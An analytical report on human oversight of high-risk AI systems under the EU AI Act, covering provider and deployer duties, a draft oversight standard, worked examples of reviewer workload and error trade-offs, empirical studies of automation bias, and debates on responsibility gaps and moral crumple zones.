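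The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer catches more errors when their judgment is independent of the first's. Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match 1,000 visitors to a list of banned fans over several seasons, and a typical reviewer confirms one false match in ten. One reviewer would turn away 100 innocent visitors, while two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would turn away 10. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer, or the same resemblance misleads both, the number could stay close to 100.

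The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are some of the main uses of the technology, and a wrong match there can lead to someone losing their liberty. The exception depends on the law, so a police force cannot decide for itself that a second reviewer is too expensive.

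Article 26 sets a separate limit for police who use a biometric identification system to search recorded footage for someone. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. The word "solely" caused much difficulty in the GDPR, and here it will presumably raise the same arguments about officers who confirm whatever the screen shows.

### What the deployer must do

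The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms. For the ambulance service, competence probably includes enough clinical knowledge to recognise a dangerous call. Authority means the supervisor can change a priority without asking a manager first. Support could include enough colleagues to share the work and a manager who does not complain about every ambulance sent unnecessarily.

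AESIA gives more concrete advice on training. It recommends testing people afterwards to confirm that they have absorbed the material, and paying special attention whenever the provider releases a new version. A supervisor who has spent a year learning where the software goes wrong may know very little about the new version.

Article 26 still requires the overseers of high-risk systems to have the training their job needs. This duty stands out more since the Omnibus weakened a more general one. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development.

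The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. AESIA recommends that the system record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. An investigator could then count how often that person overrode the system. Six months is rather short. A family that first complains in month eight may find that the deployer has lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them.

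The strongest duty in Article 26 is to suspend use of a system when the deployer has reason to consider that it may present a risk, as the Act defines it, even when used according to the instructions. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

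Suspending a system differs from pressing the stop button in Article 14, which a supervisor uses to deal with a problem during one shift. The organisation decides whether to suspend, and the evidence may be a pattern that no single supervisor can see. If four supervisors on different shifts each override the system twice in a week because it missed a heart attack, each may think it was an unlucky week, although the service has had eight misses. The duty therefore works only if someone collects the overrides and has the power to act on them.

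Banks and other financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. They must still assign people with the training and authority to oversee their credit-scoring software.

From 2 December 2027, some deployers of Annex III systems must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for that assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Article 27 requires the assessment to describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight.

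### Whose failure it is

Many failures fall clearly on one side. The table applies Articles 14 and 26 to the ambulance service.

| What goes wrong | Who breaches the duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The screen has no way to change a priority | Provider | Overseers must be able to override an output |
| The provider knows that the software misjudges callers who whisper but tells nobody | Provider | Overseers must be able to understand its limitations |
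| An untrained temporary worker supervises the night shift | Deployer | Overseers need competence and training |
| The supervisor must ring a manager before changing a priority | Deployer | Overseers need authority |
| The service carries on after a run of missed heart attacks | Deployer | It must report the risk and suspend use |

Responsibility for understaffing is harder to assign. A service that hires one reviewer when the instructions call for five has failed to follow them. If the instructions say one reviewer is enough when one cannot keep up, the provider is at fault first. But after a month of backlogs, the service has good reason to think that following the instructions is dangerous, and if it does nothing, both are in breach.

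A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose the software holds each low-priority call for 30 seconds so that a supervisor can review it, and the service cuts the hold to 10 seconds to save time. The service has at least departed from the instructions. If the change also counts as a "substantial modification", Article 25 gives the service the provider's obligations. AESIA's guideline is a little risky to rely on here, because it lets the deployer choose the system's level of autonomy. But under the Act, the deployer is free to organise its own staff and resources for the purpose of carrying out the measures that the provider has indicated.

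Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 makes the supervisor liable, because the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The Act's penalties are for infringements by "operators", and an employee who watches a screen for the ambulance service is not an operator as the Act defines the term. So if a well-trained supervisor dozes off and a caller dies, the supervisor has not infringed either article. The regulator would have to ask whether the service or the software company did anything wrong, and it might find that neither did.

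A regulator could still penalise a dentist who practises alone, but as the deployer rather than the overseer. Employment contracts, professional rules and national criminal law can also apply to an individual overseer, even if no one has breached the AI Act.

AESIA's comments on automation bias could give supervisors the wrong impression, because they say that final responsibility for a prediction or decision "is inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". This is wrong as a statement of what Articles 14 and 26 provide, though it is understandable as a way to keep people alert. Elsewhere, the same guideline places final responsibility on the people at the provider and the user organisation who are responsible for the system. An employer that copied the first statement into its training slides might teach its staff to take the blame for the employer's staffing decisions.

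### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 contains no numbers, so an engineer cannot tell from it how quickly a person must be able to react or how many outputs one person can check. Europe's standards bodies are trying to turn the article into requirements that a provider can test, in a draft European standard called prEN 18229-3:2026. Once the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it would be presumed compliant. As of October 2026, only a standard on quality management had been published, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its author keeps up to date.

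Sources from before mid-2026, including AESIA's guideline, refer to the human oversight material as prEN 18229-1, because a single part was going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Human oversight then became Part 3. *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), lists that part as a new project from March 2026.

The German standards institute published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. It sells the text from €105.20 but offers the table of contents, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for free. The headings show which subjects the drafters thought a provider should address, but not how strict the requirements are. They may also change, and the companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is marked as subject to change without notice. According to the scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness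 framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may offer little help to a deployer planning its rota.

The draft places oversight within risk management. Its headings cover, in order, the identification of risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", the selection and documentation of measures, the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, and "overload and conflict". This order is sensible because the time available to react depends on what could go wrong. The ambulance service, with invented figures, can serve as a worked example.

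### Ten seconds to act, eighteen seconds needed

In the risk scenario, the software mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and sends the call to the nurse. The priority takes effect 10 seconds after it appears on the supervisor's screen. Timing tests show that a supervisor needs 18 seconds to stop an obvious mistake: 4 to notice the call, 9 to read the summary, 3 to decide and 2 to click.

The supervisor is therefore 8 seconds too late. They may seem to have every ability in Article 14, because the screen is clear, they understand the software and the override button works, but live intervention fails every time. They can reverse the decision afterwards only if they notice that the call has already gone.

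The provider could make the software wait. A delay matters little for a call that is going to the nurse, who may not phone back for half an hour, but it could do harm in a real emergency. So the software should send ambulances at once and hold only the calls it would downgrade. If no delay were safe, the provider would need an automatic safe state instead, such as treating any call that mentions chest pain as urgent without waiting for anybody.

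A hold of exactly 18 seconds would still be too short. If 18 seconds is an average, some supervisors will take longer. There is also a queue. Suppose the software handles 1,200 calls in an eight-hour shift, and the supervisor looks at all of them. A shift has 28,800 seconds, so a call arrives every 24 seconds on average, and the supervisor is busy for 18 of those 24 seconds, or 75% of the time. Calls do not arrive at even intervals. If they come at random, three in four will arrive while the supervisor is still dealing with another one. The standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the supervisor starts on a call:

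(0.75 × 18) ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 27 seconds

Adding the 18 seconds of work brings the average delay to 45 seconds. A provider that timed one supervisor handling one call would have missed more than half of it.

Eighteen seconds is only enough to catch an obvious mistake. Suppose a proper review, in which the supervisor listens to part of the call and checks the caller's history, takes 90 seconds. Reviewing 1,200 calls would then take 30 hours in an eight-hour shift. Four reviewers would have 32 hours between them, which is just enough if nobody takes a break and the calls arrive evenly, so the service would realistically need at least five.

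This is awkward for AESIA's main recommendation, which is that in high-risk uses a person should generally validate each action, even when the volume is high. The agency calls this "human in the loop". It uses "human on the loop" for people who can reverse an action afterwards, which differs again from Methnani and colleagues' usage. In one of its examples, an official validates each award of family aid, a decision that can wait until morning without harm. In another, a doctor approves the next insulin dose before the patient fills the pump. That works for an occasional dose, but not for a pump that adjusts itself every few minutes, day and night. Where volume is high and time is short, requiring a person to approve every action is likely to cause either long queues or hasty approvals.

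### Three kinds of measure

The draft standard has headings for three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The presence of retrospective review suggests that the drafters do not expect a person to approve every output of every high-risk system.

In the control room, continuous monitoring would require a single supervisor to watch all 1,200 calls, with 24 seconds for each. The other two categories take less time but miss different things. Suppose the software gets 24 of the 1,200 calls wrong and flags 120 as uncertain, including 15 of the 24 mistakes. A supervisor can review the flagged calls properly in three hours, which leaves time for breaks and difficult periods. The supervisor doesn't see the other 9 mistakes because the software was confident about them.

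Reviewing calls afterwards can find some of the mistakes that the alerts miss, but too late for the callers. Checking a random 60 of the 1,080 unflagged calls the next day takes an hour and a half and finds half a mistake on average, or about ten over 20 shifts. Ten may be enough to show that the software does badly with, say, callers who speak through an interpreter, and the service could then have it flag all such calls. For a high-volume system, combining alerts with later sampling is probably more useful than having a tired supervisor try to watch everything. But that depends heavily on how good the alerts are, and they come from the same software that made the mistakes.

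The draft also has headings on the conditions for measures left to the deployer and on "limitations on residual risk". If the final text limits how much risk a provider may leave for the deployer's staff to manage, it would narrow the gap left by the words "either one or both" in Article 14. For remote biometric identification, one heading covers the technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs and another covers the independence of reviewers. The draft has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state. A provider planning a single "cancel" button should probably consider each of these separately.

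### Testing the overseer

The draft also has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it, although together they take up no more than a page. Article 14 mentions only awareness of automation bias, so testing goes beyond its wording.

AESIA describes one way to do it, called a forced error mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in later training. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

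The ambulance service could replay 400 recorded calls and give 20 of them a dangerously low priority. If a supervisor catches 17 of the 20, or 85%, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, because the sample is so small. The service would need to plant many more errors, or pool results across supervisors, to know whether its training had made any difference. The test is also easier than a real shift, because one call in 20 is wrong instead of one in 50, and the supervisor knows that some errors are planted.

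## How well human overseers catch errors

Anyone who claims that human oversight is effective should be able to give three numbers: the share of errors the overseer catches, the share of correct outputs the overseer wrongly overrides, and the time the checking takes. For example, if a supervisor reviewing call priorities catches 17 of 20 planted errors, that score doesn't show how many correct priorities they changed for the worse or how long callers waited in the meantime.

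*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person also leaves good outputs alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. An employer can truthfully report that its staff catch most of the software's errors even if the staff's own mistakes make the overall result worse.

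### When checking adds more errors than it removes

Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. An overseer checks every output and catches 60% of the errors, leaving 80. The overseer also wrongly overrides 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs, which adds 490 errors. The total is then 570 errors, compared with 200 without oversight.

An overseer who leaves 95% of correct outputs alone sounds careful, but there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so small slips add up. To break even, the overseer may spoil no more outputs than they rescue. They rescue 120, and 120 out of 9,800 is about 1.2%. In general:

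break-even rate of wrongful overrides = catch rate × error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)

If the software got 20% of its outputs wrong, the same overseer could wrongly override up to 15% of the correct ones without doing net damage. With an error rate of 0.5%, the limit would be 0.3%. An upgrade that reduces the software's errors can therefore turn a useful overseer into a harmful one, even though the person works as before.

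The count weights all errors equally, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. In the ambulance control room, a missed error might leave a heart attack patient waiting for a nurse, while a wrongful override might send an ambulance to someone with a sprained ankle. Preventing 120 missed errors justifies 490 wrongful overrides if each missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a wrongful override. That seems likely for heart attacks, as long as the city has enough ambulances. It is harder to argue in recruitment, where a good candidate loses the job whether the software or the recruiter makes the mistake.

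The calculation also assumes that the overseer replaces each wrong output they catch with a right one. It leaves out the time spent checking. At one minute per output, checking takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks, which the firm could have spent improving the software.

### Automation bias and Ben Green's critique

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In a simulated flight task published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students an automated aid that was usually right. Those students missed events that the aid failed to flag, sometimes followed its advice when reliable gauges contradicted it, and did worse than students who had only the gauges.

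Wrong suggestions from AI can mislead experts too. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms next to suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong. No hospital would knowingly keep a product with that error rate, so the experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a specialist, but not how often this happens in practice.

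*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in the participants' decisions.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. He argued that the evidence suggested people could not provide the oversight these policies required, and that the promise of a human check made it easier for governments to defend using faulty algorithms. Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency went ahead.

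In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on the system, lack time or know too little to challenge it. They still think the extra safeguard seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. But adding an overseer doesn't necessarily reduce errors, because the overseer can also introduce them, for example by wrongly overriding 5% of correct outputs. Their other reasons for human oversight don't depend on how many errors overseers catch. A human overseer can be held legally accountable, though whether that is fair to the overseer is a separate question. A person may also notice what a fixed rule ignores, such as that a pupil is failing because they look after their siblings.

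Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they respond by adding layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs, others look for patterns over weeks and retrain the system, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. They partly concede Green's point, since the organisation does much of the work that the policies he criticised left to one person.

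Most empirical work on overseeing AI consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Success or failure in these tasks does not prove that oversight would succeed or fail at work.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

One of the largest experiments on the subject comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory AI from producing discriminatory results.

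To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany in February 2023 and gave them two tasks. In one, which stood in for a job, people added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, which stood in for a loan, each person received 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how many to send back to the lender.

The team used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

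That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose which of these applicants to hire or lend to. 460 of them worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Each professional picked one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The AI's advice was a grade for each applicant, broken down by characteristic. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

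The AI's advice had little influence on the deciders. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. The advice also did not improve their results, which were no better than random choice would have produced. Bankers with the generic AI would have got back an average of 110 points for every 100 they lent, compared with 120 if they had always followed its advice.

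Although deciders followed the advice only weakly, it still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, deciders tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German deciders kept their preference for Germans. The generic AI made deciders less likely to choose Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's conference paper, reports that the generic AI also turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women, but the detailed analysis in the full report found this reversal among male deciders and a weaker effect among female deciders.

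The decision-makers also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who used the discriminatory AI rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair AI, despite the warning. Those who said they had relied on the advice were no more likely than the rest to have followed it. An employer will therefore probably learn very little by asking staff how critically they use a system.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, and that their deciders showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias. The first conclusion seems right for this experiment, but it is less clear how far it applies to a real bank. The experiment used a number-adding task instead of a real job, and the deciders knew only six things about each applicant, so they had little of the local knowledge that is supposed to make human checks useful. They also got no feedback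 on their choices. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals found the set-up relevant to their work but objected to the choice of characteristics and the format of the advice.

The set-up also differed from the oversight described in Article 14 of the AI Act. No decision took effect until a person made it, so in Baum and Laux's terms these people were gates rather than overseers. The experiment does not report what share of errors they caught. It shows that having a professional make the final choice does not remove a model's bias, and that the professional may add some of their own.

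### Intensive care, food benefits and child protection

Physicians did much better in a simulated intensive care ward. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 physicians treat six patients each, with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians prescribed two drugs for sepsis, then saw an AI recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine from administering it. Four of each physician's six recommendations were safe, and the other two were badly wrong, with extreme doses of one or both drugs.

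The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76), or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. But they also stopped 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). If stopping a safe recommendation counts as an error, oversight reduced the total from 76 errors to about 57.

That gain depends on how often the AI was wrong. At the same rejection rates, oversight would cause more errors than it prevented if fewer than about 26% of recommendations were unsafe, and a real product would presumably be far safer than that. However, a physician who rejects a safe dose usually prescribes another, which may be just as safe. The physicians' own prescriptions varied widely even when they had identical information. Rejecting a third of the safe advice might therefore make the software pointless without harming the patient.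 The physicians had no time pressure and no other patients to look after.

In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. The 31 caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. The other 94 saw a suggested answer to every question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were correct.

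Suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised the caseworkers' score to 76%, a large improvement but still some 20 points below the accuracy of the suggestions themselves. Even when every suggestion was correct, the caseworkers got only 65% of the hardest questions right, so they were rejecting good advice where they needed it. On easy questions, where they had less need of advice, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, whereas a caseworker on the job could check a policy manual.

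The two comparisons measure different effects. A seller may be right that its chatbot makes caseworkers far more accurate, but that doesn't show that the caseworkers make the chatbot safer, which is the assumption behind a law requiring oversight.

The most encouraging evidence comes from real child-protection decisions in the United States, where social workers must decide quickly whether to send an investigator when someone reports suspected abuse. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of about five workers could consult a risk score for some families but not others. The score, from 1 to 20, estimated the chance that the authorities would later place the child in foster care. Teams did not have to consult it, but did so in at least 73% of decisions.

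Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not choose which families to investigate by score alone. Notes from their discussions suggest that, with a score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

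Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because legal and practical constraints meant the trial could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. Still, the trial is a serious challenge to Green's argument, because it tested a government algorithm in real use with workers who were free to ignore it. The workers had two advantages over the decision-makers in the Joint Research Centre experiment: they had information that the model lacked, such as what the caller had just reported, and they discussed each case with colleagues.

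### Why overseers miss errors

People's attention fades when little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of the hand, and they began to miss more of them within half an hour. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

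Many oversight experiments are hard to interpret because errors are rarer in real use than in the experiments. The intensive care physicians saw unsafe advice in a third of cases, and the radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40. A person who checks software with a 2% error rate will probably catch a smaller share of its errors than these studies suggest. They may also override fewer correct outputs, because they have learned to trust the software.

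Anchoring, by contrast, affects even overseers who are paying full attention. Once they have seen an answer, they tend to use it as the starting point for their own judgment. The intensive care physicians had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, but they changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's. Anchoring seems particularly hard to resist when the AI's answer is difficult to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI the harder its output is to verify.

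Time pressure limits how much anyone can verify. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were design workshops and produced no figure for the share of errors caught. Time pressure plausibly worsens automation bias, but much of the literature assumes this without testing it. For example, one trial registration on MedPath lists time constraints, fatigue and financial incentives as aggravating factors, although the trial has not yet measured anything.

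Overseers' skills can also fade. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while depriving them of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI use may explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, the doctors became worse at the task they would need to perform when the AI failed.

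Some overseers notice an error and let it pass. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that people lose the ability to detect errors when the burden of questioning the system outweighs the apparent benefit of checking it. Colleagues can also influence overseers. In the intensive care study, the nurse followed a script to try to talk each physician out of one decision about unsafe advice. Only two of the 38 physicians switched from stopping the advice to accepting it, and both were junior.

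### Remedies with experimental evidence

Some evidence supports planting errors in training. In a 2008 laboratory study, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience failures of an automated aid while learning to use it. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though not always thoroughly enough to avoid following bad advice. AESIA's forced error mode works on the same principle, so the study supports using that mode for training, but it does not show that the effect lasts through a year of night shifts.

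Some evidence also supports having people decide before they see the AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other designs meant to make people think. As a group, the designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But participants liked them least, and a firm may be tempted to switch off a feature that its staff dislike and that slows them down.

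Another approach is to warn overseers when advice may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, having inserted serious errors into the advice for three of them. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal showing how far to trust the advice in each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the advice alone, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

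It is unclear which of the two cues helped. The traffic light came from three other language models, so the physicians were partly relying on other AI systems. If all the models shared a mistake, the light could be green when the physician most needed a warning.

The evidence that training people about AI helps them catch its errors is weak. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises an earlier trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received flawed AI advice still did significantly worse than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians from the effects of flawed advice.

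Evidence on workload is mostly indirect. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people noticed failures of a reliable automated system well when monitoring was their only job, but poorly when they were also doing two other tasks by hand. This is a reason to relieve overseers of other duties. The study did not measure how many loan files or emergency calls one person can check in an hour, and a sensible limit would differ between the two.

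*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. Eye-tracking data from the intensive care study is consistent with this. Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't spend more time on the explanations or go back to the patient's chart more often.

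### Proposals that still need testing

Gaudeul and colleagues suggest telling decision-makers when to override the AI, having them justify their overrides, and showing them data on their own performance and biases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents these measures as part of a shift from individual overseers to a system of checks. The measures respond to complaints from the interviews, but the experiment did not test any of them. Requiring a written justification could even backfire, because a clerk who has to explain every override but no agreement will find it easier to agree with the AI.

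In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends structured checks for contradictions and a "diagnostic time-out" when the AI's output conflicts with what the clinician sees at the bedside. The time-out can only help if the clinician notices the conflict, and a tired clinician may miss it.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which concerns AI judgment in science, proposes running human oversight as an experiment. Somebody first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy, then plants one known error. Later steps include comparing neutral conditions with ones that explicitly call for an audit, and recalculating quantities from the inputs to find where the work went wrong. The procedure is not designed to score overseers, but an employer could adapt it to measure all three numbers if it timed the checking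 and included correct outputs as well as planted errors.

Such a test would have to be fairly large. In the example of 10,000 outputs, the overseer breaks even at a wrongful override rate of about 1.2%. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer's rate is below that, an employer would need to test them on about 250 outputs known to be correct, and the overseer would have to override none of them.

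## The argument that the operator should stay accountable

Suppose software at a city benefits office decides whose housing payments to stop, and a reviewer can cancel each decision before it takes effect. The software wrongly decides to stop a family's payments, the reviewer lets the decision through, and the family loses its home. Many people would say the reviewer should answer for this, because catching such mistakes was their job. In this argument, the "operator" is the person overseeing the system, not the firm that runs it.

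The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone must answer for harm that a system causes.
2. A person can fairly be blamed only for what they could foresee and control.
3. The assigned overseer has that knowledge and control.
4. Therefore the overseer answers.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because knowledge and control are necessary for blame but don't establish it. An overseer who has both may be to blame, but so may a developer who knew about the flaw and kept quiet. The argument also uses "answer" to mean both accountability and blame. The reviewer may owe the office an honest account of what happened without being at fault, and most of the objections to the argument don't rule out this weaker duty.

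### Harms with no culprit

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) disputes the claim that someone must answer for what a machine does. With an ordinary machine, he argues, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. The operator therefore has control, and accepts responsibility for the results by running the machine as specified. Someone who burns their house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

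Machines that learn during use don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lifts would learn in that building, and nobody there told them to ignore the 34th floor. A system that learns by trial and error will make errors, so the mistake isn't a defect in the usual sense. Matthias calls cases like this a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's action to fairly take responsibility for it.

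An obvious remedy is to have a person check the output and take responsibility for it. Matthias considers this for software that diagnoses lung cancer and rejects it in a footnote. He argues that the software is meant for places with no specialist, and that nobody would need it if a specialist could check every diagnosis. His argument is hasty, because checking an answer can take less time than producing one, and a good checker can improve a good system. But he has noticed that the more thorough the check, the less money the machine saves, which gives an employer a reason to pay someone to sign off on the output without checking it thoroughly.

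Sometimes nobody is to blame for a harm, even when the machine involved does not learn. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. The claim that someone must answer for a harm is therefore plausible if it means that someone should explain the harm or pay for it, but false if it means that someone must deserve blame.

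The gap may also be narrower than Matthias suggests. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that one wouldn't necessarily be a problem. It adds that developers who can't predict a system's decisions have to think harder than other designers about what could go wrong. Matthias allows that the lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Everyone involved in the benefits case could foresee that the software would sometimes stop the wrong family's payments, even though nobody at the office could have predicted that it would happen to this family on this Tuesday. A complete gap is probably rare for organisations that choose where to use a system and how many staff should check it.

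### Blame and liability

Most people would accept that blame is fair only if a person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. The law applies the same principle to most serious crimes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They warn that if politicians insist on holding someone responsible who lacked control, the result may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Some lesser offences are exceptions. In Britain, for example, a driver who breaks the speed limit commits an offence even if the speedometer was faulty.

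Strict liability in civil law doesn't depend on fault, so the premise doesn't limit it. A legislature could make the benefits office or the software firm pay for the family's loss without requiring proof that an employee was at fault.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tort liability in general (civil liability for wrongs such as careless injury), like strict liability, requires only fairly simple causal control. This is too broad, because negligence, the most familiar tort, depends on what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen and done. A reviewer sued for negligence could reply that any reasonable reviewer with the same screen and workload would have missed the error too.

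### The moral crumple zone

The premise that the assigned overseer has the necessary knowledge and control is the weakest of the three, because assigning someone to oversee a system does not ensure that they have either. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) describes what happens when the premise is false. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

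One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

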